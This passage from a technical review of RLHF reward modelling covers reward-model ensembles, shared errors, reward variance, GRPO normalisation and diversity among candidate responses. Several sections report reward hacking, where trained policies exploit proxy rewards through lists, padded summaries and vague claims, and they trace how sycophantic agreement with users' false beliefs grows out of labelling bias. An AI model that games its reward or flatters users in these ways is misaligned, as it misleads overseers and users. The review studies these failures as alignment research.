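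In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles also helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit added to that of using a larger reward model.

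Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later derived all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores, but pays a KL cost for doing so. If that cost has the same coefficient as the policy's KL penalty, the resulting score is

R = −(1/β) · log[(1/J) · Σ exp(−β r_j)].

R approaches the mean score as the optimisation strength β approaches zero, and the lowest score as β grows without limit. In between, R is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, or exactly that if the scores are normally distributed. The penalty for disagreement between the reward models therefore grows as optimisation gets stronger.

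The variance-penalised rule can fail when the scores form two groups. Hahami and colleagues consider a response that eight of ten members score highly and two score low. If those scores are 2 and −1 and β = 4, the full formula gives −0.60, but the variance-penalised rule gives −1.48, which is lower than any member's score. Small ensembles also estimate variance badly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

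### Why separate pretraining helps

Coste and colleagues' proxies all started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which part of a large web corpus the model read. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences.

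The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when used to select responses. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored them 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them 2.35. Two models chose the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed and in 40% if they did not.

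A likely explanation is that pretraining largely determines the embedding. Models with the same pretraining start with the same distinctions and the same accidental associations between features, and fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons leaves many of these in place. The models therefore tend to make the same errors, and averaging removes fewer of them than it would if the models had been pretrained separately.

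The next table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the policy before optimisation, according to the scores of a larger reward model, T5-XXL. Each chosen summary came from a set of 64, and each ensemble averaged the scores of its five members.

| Reward model used for selection | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
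| Five fine-tuning seeds | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each, or 3.85 billion in total, did about as well as one model of 3 billion. But five of the smallest models, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, did worse than a single model of 770 million, so several small models can't always replace a larger one.

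The results were less favourable with reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty by cutting its coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the T5-XXL score of the Reddit summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also got worse, but by less, from −0.34 to −0.82. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and a coefficient of 0.01, ensembles scored about the same with different pretraining seeds (2.37) as with different fine-tuning seeds (2.36), while single models scored 1.73.

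T5-XXL had been trained on the same human preferences as the models it was evaluating, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to compare responses. These comparisons confirmed the advantage of ensembles but revealed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's evaluation had.

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, which is a problem for every combining rule except the mean. If one model scores every response 5 points higher than another does, the minimum is always the second model's score, and the first model has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))² during training, which keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

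### The faults that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that ensembles failed to prevent, and found five. They used the reward models with 770 million parameters and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

The assistant began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data, but roughly 50% of the responses from the policy trained on the ensemble and from those trained on three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Labellers had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but the trained policies went far beyond anything in the preference data. News summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, perhaps because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

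Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how the members extrapolate. An ensemble's members often score doubtful cases differently close to the training data, but as the policy moves away from that data, the members can all confidently continue the same trend. The lists are harder to explain, since they were no more common among preferred responses than rejected ones. Something else the members shared, such as the architecture or the pretraining corpus, may have been the cause.

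Coste and colleagues' more optimistic results are compatible with these, because their gold model may have overrated lists or long answers too.

### How much error an average removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of why some errors survive. After putting the members' scores on a common scale, they write

r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y),

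where q is the response's true quality, b_j is a constant that model j adds to every response to the prompt, and e_j is its remaining error. The constants do not affect which response wins, but the errors do. By construction, each model's errors average zero over the candidate responses, so an error here means overrating some responses relative to others.

Suppose each model's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

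Var(ē) = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If their correlation ρ is 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.60σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505σ². Adding more models can't bring it below 0.5σ², which is the variance from averaging two independent models.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot detect the remaining error from the members' scores alone, even by checking how much they disagree. Suppose five models score a response 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. If its true quality is 3, the average is exactly right. If its true quality is 1, every model overrates it by about 2 points, but the scores and their spread are the same. In general, adding any amount to the true quality q and subtracting it from every model's error e_j leaves the scores unchanged.

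Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members. Once the prompt constants are equal across models, its average is

E[D] = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

where D is the variance of the members' scores for one response. Adding this to the variance of the average error gives exactly σ². For a given σ², models that disagree more therefore have a more accurate average. With five models and ρ = 0.5, the two parts are 0.4σ² and 0.6σ². If ρ rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² and the error of the average rises to 0.92σ². The members look most reassuring when averaging has helped least.

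A variance penalty can still protect against a response that one member greatly overrates, but not against lists if every member overrates them equally.

### A limit on what selection can exploit

Variance describes typical errors, but best-of-N selection tends to pick candidates with unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab bound the resulting damage under two main assumptions. The first is that the candidates come from a specified distribution on which the errors average zero. The second is that large values of the average error ē are no more likely than under a normal distribution, in the sense that E[exp(t·ē)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every number t. If ē is normally distributed, v is its variance. The errors of different candidates need not be independent.

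For any positive t, the largest of N errors then satisfies

E[max ē] ≤ (1/t) · log Σ E[exp(t·ē)] ≤ (log N)/t + tv/2.

Minimising the right-hand side over t gives √(2v log N). On average, the winner's score therefore overstates its quality by at most this much plus the average prompt constant. The loss in quality, compared with picking the truly best candidate, is at most twice as large, because the winner can only displace a better response if its error exceeds that response's error by at least the difference in quality.

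Correlated errors limit how much an ensemble lowers the bound. If errors are normal, one model choosing among 16 responses has the same bound as five models with ρ = 0.5 choosing among about 100. Without raising the bound, a hundred such models could choose among about 240 responses, while five models with independent errors could choose among a million.

These are worst-case limits, and some are very loose. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and N, the average loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The assumptions are also hard to guarantee during policy training, because training changes the distribution of responses and may move the policy to a region where the errors no longer average zero. That seems to have happened with Eisenstein's lists and long summaries.

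### Audits of real reward models

Applying this account to real models requires an outside measure of quality. In one audit, Afrin and Shihab used a separate reward model from the Llama family as a stand-in for true quality. They audited five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and the results cover 200 test prompts.

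| Generator and number of reward models | Error variance of the average | Overstatement of the winner | Loss in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, one | 1.80 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2, four | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, one | 2.07 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen, four | 1.28 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging reduced the overstatement in the scores by 33% and 46%, but it reduced the loss in quality of the choices by only 10% and 16%. The larger ensembles contained different kinds of model as well as more models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of number.

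A second audit removed this problem by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong. On 120 test problems, the average of all five selected a correct answer from 32 candidates 10.0% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%, since many problems had no correct candidate. The five-model average selected correct answers 2.8 points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its overstatement was 0.107 lower. More elaborate rules, including the minimum and a variance penalty, did not clearly beat the plain mean. The generator was right only about 3% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models.

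Measuring shared error is difficult when no exact answer exists. If the stand-in for quality has its own independent errors, subtracting it from every member's score creates an apparent error that all the members share. Two stand-ins with independent errors would solve this, because their errors cancel in the covariance between the two sets of measurements. But Afrin and Shihab found that two held-out reward models from different families agreed only moderately on GSM8K (rank correlation 0.42) and tended to give opposite rankings on open-ended prompts (−0.21). On the open-ended prompts, where preferences matter most, the measured error depended heavily on which reward model served as the standard.

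They also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume normal errors, but it was uninformative in practice because, with 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with an estimated variance of 0.017. They estimated that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

### What a very large ensemble converges to

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyse how the error that reward models share affects the policy. They treat the reward models as independent draws from a training procedure and call their expected score r̄. The average score of an ensemble of n models, R_n, approaches r̄ as n grows. They prove that the true reward of the ideal policy for R_n approaches the true reward of the ideal policy for r̄ at a rate of 1/√n.

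The proof has two steps. First, the true rewards of two ideal policies differ by at most a constant times the typical difference between their reward functions, measured on the base policy's responses. Second, the typical difference between R_n and r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for any average of independent draws. Quadrupling the number of reward models therefore halves the upper bound on the remaining gap in true reward.

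If r̄ equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble yields the best possible policy. If r̄ is biased, the ensemble yields the policy that is optimal for the biased reward. Suppose a base policy answers in lists 8% of the time, as in the human data, and every reward model adds the same bonus δ for lists. If lists are otherwise no better or worse, the optimal policy under r̄ uses them half the time once βδ reaches 2.44. Adding more models doesn't change this, because averaging doesn't remove a bonus they all share.

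The theorem requires bounded scores, and in the worst case its constant grows exponentially with β. With scores between −3 and 3, the constant can reach about 400 at β = 1 and 330,000 at β = 2. The theorem also describes the ideal policy rather than an actual training run, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

The bias in the average reward r̄ depends on how the developer trains the reward models. If they all start from one pretrained model, r̄ includes every error they inherit from it. If each starts from a model pretrained with a different seed, errors specific to one seed average out, but errors due to the architecture, the web corpus or the preference labels remain.

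### Cheap and costly ways to make members differ

Pretraining five models is expensive, so most ensembles share a backbone. They vary in how much of it they share.

| Members | What can differ | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear heads on a frozen backbone | The weights on the embedding | The embedding |
| LoRA adapters | The head and limited changes to the backbone | The pretrained weights |
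| Different fine-tuning seeds | The head and the fine-tuned backbone | The pretrained starting point |
| Different pretraining seeds | The whole network | The architecture, corpus and labels |

Linear heads have the fewest weights to train. The embedding of Gemma-2B has 2,048 coordinates, so ten linear heads on a frozen copy have only 20,480 trained weights in total. However, the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear head is convex, and with a penalty on the size of the weights it has a single minimum. Ten heads trained fully on the same comparisons would all reach it and give the same scores. To make the heads differ, a developer has to stop training early, keep them near different starting points or train them on different data. Even then, their average is itself a linear head on the same embedding.

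LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices to selected weight matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 65,536 weights instead of 4.2 million. This rank limits the change to the network and is unrelated to the number of preference directions. Each adapter changes the embedding, so one reward model in the ensemble can separate two responses that another treats as identical.

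*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of these designs. It tests 20 small nonlinear heads on a frozen backbone, eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear head, and a method that randomly switches off parts of a DPO model. The Bayesian head uses one set of weights and calculates how uncertain they are. Its uncertainty about a response is

u = √(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ),

where φ is the response's embedding and H adds up the directions in which the training pairs differed, plus a constant. The uncertainty is high if the response lies in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered. It can be low for a long response that the head overrates, as long as the training pairs varied a lot in length.

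The comparison used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three preference datasets and the RewardBench test. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. When the backbone was a general language model, the LoRA adapters and DPO did better than the methods with a frozen backbone. When the backbone was already a reward model trained on about 26 million comparisons, the frozen methods improved greatly, and the Bayesian head came first in most settings. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method, although the gains from size diminished because larger models were more overconfident.

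This suggests that heads that need little compute work well once the embedding contains the right distinctions. *RewardUQ* measures predictions on fixed comparisons and trains no policies, so it doesn't show that these heads prevent reward hacking.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used disagreement between reward models in training. They fine-tuned ten reward models from Gemma-2B on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. They then trained policies with a KL penalty that was stronger for responses on which the models disagreed. In a simple example with three possible responses, this kind of caution cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. With GPT-2 as the policy, results varied less from run to run. But their theory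 assumes that each score is the true reward plus independent noise with a mean of zero, so it excludes errors that the models share.

### Which preferences survive averaging

Averaging helps most with a preference that all the members represent but score unreliably, because their separate mistakes partly cancel. A preference that only one of five members represents reaches the average at a fifth of its strength. A developer could make up for this by raising β fivefold, but that would also strengthen every shared error. For example, a shared bonus of 0.5 for lists multiplies the odds of a list by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 12 at β = 5.

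Averaging reward models cannot recover a minority preference that each model has already averaged out. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a question, every model learns roughly the same small reward gap, so the models' scores are similar even though the annotators disagree.

The members might instead disagree for a good reason, such as having learned from different groups of people. Suppose two of five members score information about Pell Grants at 3 and the other three score it at 0, while all five score a general answer at 0.5. The mean is higher for the grant information, at 1.2 against 0.5. But its worst-case score is 0 and its variance-penalised score at λ = 0.5 is 0.12, so both cautious rules rank the general answer higher. They treat a real difference in what people need as if it were measurement error. Afrin and Shihab's equations don't separate the two either, because they define one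 true quality for each response and count every departure from it as error.

Averaging reward models cannot recover a preference that none of them represents. More models trained by the same procedure would miss it too, and because they would agree, a developer could not detect the omission by looking for disagreement. The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as answers that can be checked or new human judgements of the trained policy's responses.

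## Why an accurate reward model can leave the policy almost unchanged

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still barely change the policy trained on it. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

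Var_π[r] = E_π[(r(x,y) − r̄(x))²],

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to x. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently. Because the average runs over the policy's own responses, the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

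Suppose the base policy writes responses A, B and C equally often, and C is the best and A the worst. Two reward models both have perfect accuracy, but one scores the responses 0, 1 and 2, and the other scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02.

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number θ, and its probability is proportional to e^θ. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the number for response y is

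π(y|x) · (r(x,y) − r̄(x)).

| Scores of A, B, C | Reward variance | Gradient for A, B, C | Ideal policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | −0.33, 0, +0.33 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.000067 | −0.0033, 0, +0.0033 | 33.0%, 33.3%, 33.7% |

The second gradient is a hundred times smaller. The absolute values of the entries in such a gradient add up to the average distance of the scores from their mean, which is never more than their standard deviation. The gradient must therefore be small when the reward variance is low.

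A learning rate a hundred times higher would make up the difference only if the objective had no KL penalty. With the penalty, a higher learning rate increases the effect of both the reward and the penalty on each update by the same factor. The policy reaches its optimum sooner, but for the second reward model that optimum is almost identical to the base policy. To get the same ideal policy from both reward models, a developer would have to make the KL coefficient a hundred times smaller for the second, which would make its inverse, the optimisation strength β, a hundred times larger.

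Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so both reward models would choose the same response every time. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model does better under best-of-N than a perfectly accurate one.

Weakening the KL penalty, or multiplying every score by a constant above 1, may not solve the problem. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and when the true gradient is tiny, noise can dominate the estimate. Multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the scores did not change their results. A single multiplier also can't correct a reward model that separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

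### The theorem

The main theorem concerns the time t that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by an amount γ. Let V be the reward variance under the base policy, averaged over the training prompts. Then

t ≥ min{1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7β/3)} / (8L²J²) · V^(−1/3),

where β is again the inverse of the KL coefficient, L is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and J is the largest effect that a small change in the network's parameters can have on its next-token scores during that time. The bound holds whether the reward that must rise is the reward model's score or the true reward.

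The theorem assumes scores between −1 and 1, a policy that writes one token at a time, and training that follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. To rule out a gradient that starts small and grows quickly, Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the parameters stay close to their starting point for a long time.

If V falls by a factor of 10,000, as in the example, the minimum time rises by a factor of about 22. For the simple policy with one number per response, a similar bound rises by a factor of 100. These bounds describe how training time scales but don't predict how long an actual run will take. With responses of up to 512 tokens, the term 8L² alone exceeds two million. In theory, J could also grow during training and offset a low variance.

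A second theorem, which covers only the simple policies, shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee fast improvement. For any base policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. There is also a reward model that orders almost every pair of responses wrongly but raises the true reward quickly, because it gives one good response a very high score. Both slow and fast reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are worse.

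### Training with less accurate reward models

To test this, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads, as the gold model. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of compared responses. The share of training pairs written by the policy varied across the five models, from 0% to 100%. They also multiplied the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts to make a reward model that was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

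They then trained the policy on about 8,300 other prompts with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. The table describes the gold model, its compressed version and three of the five trained reward models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
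| Trained on the policy's pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers put all the scores on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses. A variance of 0.256 therefore means only about a quarter of the variation in the gold scores was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was variation between prompts, which the policy can't learn from because it can't choose its prompts.

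Training on the compressed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the gold scores raised the gold reward less than training on one of the proxies. The proxies' advantage faded with longer training. With the proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. With the accurate reward models, the policy also reached any given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the base policy.

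After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. The 0.98 is partly a result of the units, since the same change in a policy's behaviour raises the score more when the scores are further apart. The 0.83 comes from only six reward models and was the highest correlation with the rise in gold reward. The correlation was 0.41 with a smaller Pythia policy, 0.39 with that policy and a different gold model, and 0.26 when the researchers had fine-tuned the smaller policy on the reward models' own training data. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in gold reward better in all of these settings, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94. The experiments are good evidence that low variance slows training, but variance alone is an unreliable guide to choosing a reward model.

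### Different base policies, different reward models

Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent response and −1 to all others. If the base policy produces the excellent response 30% of the time, the reward variance is 0.84. If it produces that response once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is 0.0004, and the policy barely changes early in training. Razin and colleagues use reward models of this kind to prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the base policy.

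They looked for the same effect with four public reward models and six base policies. The table gives the rise in gold reward, averaged over three runs.

| Base policy | GRM (Gemma, 2B) | GRM (Llama, 3B) | Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
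| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The choice of base policy can change which reward model works best, but often it doesn't. In the clearest reversal, the Tulu reward model ranked first with Llama-3.2-1B and last with the instruction-tuned version. With all three larger policies, the GRM reward model built on Llama ranked first, although its lead with the instruction-tuned policy was smaller than the variation between runs.

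High reward variance does not guarantee a high gold reward. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for every policy and, in all but one case, clearly the largest rise in its own score. But it ordered only 64% to 68% of the policies' own responses correctly, and the policies trained with it usually had among the lowest gold rewards.

### Dividing by the spread

Many developers now train with GRPO, which in its standard form removes the effect of scale. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and replaces each score r_i with an advantage:

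A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

where both the mean and the standard deviation come from the group. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The hundredfold difference between the two reward models disappears.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policy that GRPO converges to. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by σ, so a low σ also weakens the KL penalty. With groups of two responses, only the order of the scores matters, because the advantages are always +1 and −1.

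Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often, one scores 0.01 higher, and the KL coefficient is 0.04, the default in a widely used training library. Under the ordinary objective, the ideal policy gives the better answer 56% of the time. By Vojnovic and Yun's formulas, GRPO gives it 98% of the time with groups of two and more than 99.9% with very large groups. A gap of 0.0001 would lead to the same result. (The formulas ignore GRPO's limit on the size of each update, and GRPO's penalty differs slightly from the usual one.)

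Dividing by the spread can therefore let a real preference influence training even when it barely affects the scores, but it amplifies a meaningless difference just as much. Suppose the true differences in quality between a policy's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Quality then accounts for only 4% of the variance in the scores. This prompt would hardly affect training without the division, which makes it count as much as a prompt on which the responses clearly differ. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

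Experiments with learned rewards mostly favour leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained against a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Removing the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 61.2% and made its responses slightly more varied. On mathematics problems, where an exact check gave each answer 0 or 1, the division made little difference. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes groups in which the division amplified sampling noise from a variance of about 0.00001 to a variance of 1. Dropping the division but still subtracting the mean improved training substantially. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) links the same amplification to reward hacking.

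Dividing by the spread also discards information about how many people hold a preference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommender models with a reward equal to the share of people who named an item. If 40 people responded, an item that one person named can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named, when each is the only item in its group to earn a reward. One run with this reward diverged, but another that also controlled output length trained normally, so the paper treats this fortyfold amplification as a worst case. *AlphaBet* (2026) found a related distortion in models that forecast events. Dividing by the spread made their probabilities too extreme but barely changed how often their top choice was right.

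Razin and colleagues repeated part of their second experiment with GRPO. For Llama-3.2-1B, the results varied less across the four reward models, with gold rewards rising by 0.274 to 0.290 instead of 0.274 to 0.320. For Pythia-1B, the increases still varied widely, from 0.067 to 0.131. GRPO's normalisation therefore doesn't make all reward models equally useful, which is expected when they also differ in accuracy.

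Normalisation also doesn't help a weak preference when the same score reflects a much stronger one. If A, B and C score 0, 0.01 and 2, their advantages are −0.71, −0.70 and 1.41. The policy learns to prefer C, but it still gets almost no signal to prefer B to A. A reward model that gives 2 points for length and 0.01 for accuracy has a high reward variance and would pass a check on variance alone. How strongly the policy learns a particular preference depends on that preference's covariance with the scores, and low variance only limits how large that covariance can be.

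Other researchers try to increase the variation in rewards. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, so it favours high-variance prompts in training. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts an existing reward model's scores to raise their variance. Neither approach can separate responses that don't differ in the quality people prefer.

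### When the candidates are all alike

The same problem arises earlier, when developers collect the comparisons. A comparison trains the reward model only on properties that differ between the two responses. If every candidate answer to a grieving user is secular, people who would have preferred a religious answer can't show it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples, totalling 15,000 people, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, usually one at each end of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth was a default response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

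The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced response but spread widely in all directions. Some of this spread would appear even if people chose at random, because each person's average is based on only a handful of choices.

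The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the people surveyed. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably make the values more varied. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from one model, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases and survival values in 30%.

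Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four candidate responses together and make them "represent diverse values", instead of sampling each response independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction named no particular values, but the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. Independent sampling would need about 23 responses per set, instead of four, to reach 60% for traditional responses, assuming each response had the same chance of being traditional.

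To see whether this helped training, they built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. The first used independent samples from one Llama model, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge labelled each pair according to one of the four values. They then trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. Win rates were close to chance with the first two datasets and about 70% to 90% with the third, so sampling one model with a better instruction was more useful than sampling 21 models in the usual way.

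The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, applying one value consistently. The experiment therefore shows that the varied candidates made a preference learnable, but not that people would like the resulting policies better.

The researchers used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal weights among 200 of its annotators, so varied candidates don't guarantee that a reward model can tell those people apart.

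Training a reward model on varied candidate responses does not make the policy's own responses varied. Suppose the reward model learns to recognise when a user would prefer a traditional answer, but only 15% of the policy's sets of four responses contain one. In the other 85%, best-of-four cannot select a traditional answer and GRPO cannot reinforce one, however accurate the reward model is.

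## How a preference in the labels grows in the policy, and what happens to those left out

When a reward model gives different scores to a policy's responses, a mild preference in the labels can become a strong tendency in the policy. Shapira and colleagues trace one such preference, for agreeing with a user's false belief, from the labellers' choices to the reward and then to the policy.

### How agreement grows

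Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. Some of the base policy's responses agree, and others correct the mistake. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing responses and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. For a yes-or-no behaviour like this, the covariance identity takes a simple form:

odds of agreement under the ideal policy = (m₁ / m₀) · odds of agreement under the base policy.

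Agreement therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When β is small, the direction of change depends only on the mean reward gap:

Δ = mean score of agreeing responses − mean score of correcting responses.

If Δ is positive, weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic, but strong optimisation can make it less so. Suppose the base policy agrees half the time and every agreeing response scores 1. Ninety percent of the corrections are curt and score 0, while the other 10% are tactful and well explained and score 3. The corrections average 0.3, so the mean gap is 0.7 in favour of agreement.

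| Optimisation strength β | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 15% |

At β = 2, the rare excellent corrections outweigh everything else. The reversal can also go the other way, as in the earlier example where rare, very high scores for flattery came to dominate the policy. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores of 128 responses to each of three prompts and found them skewed to different degrees, so the mean gap is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak.

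### The labelling bias behind the gap

The mean reward gap, Δ, comes from "mixed pairs", in which labellers compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues define the labelling bias B as the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs. If the labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores in each pair differ by log(P / (1 − P)), so averaging over the pairs gives Δ = B. For example, if labellers prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, Δ is 0.41.

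B can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% agree with something so harmful that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, yet B is −0.09, because near-certain losses count heavily on the log-odds scale.

This argument holds even for a strong reward model. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. Such a model would learn the labellers' bias perfectly, and a policy trained on it would still become more sycophantic.

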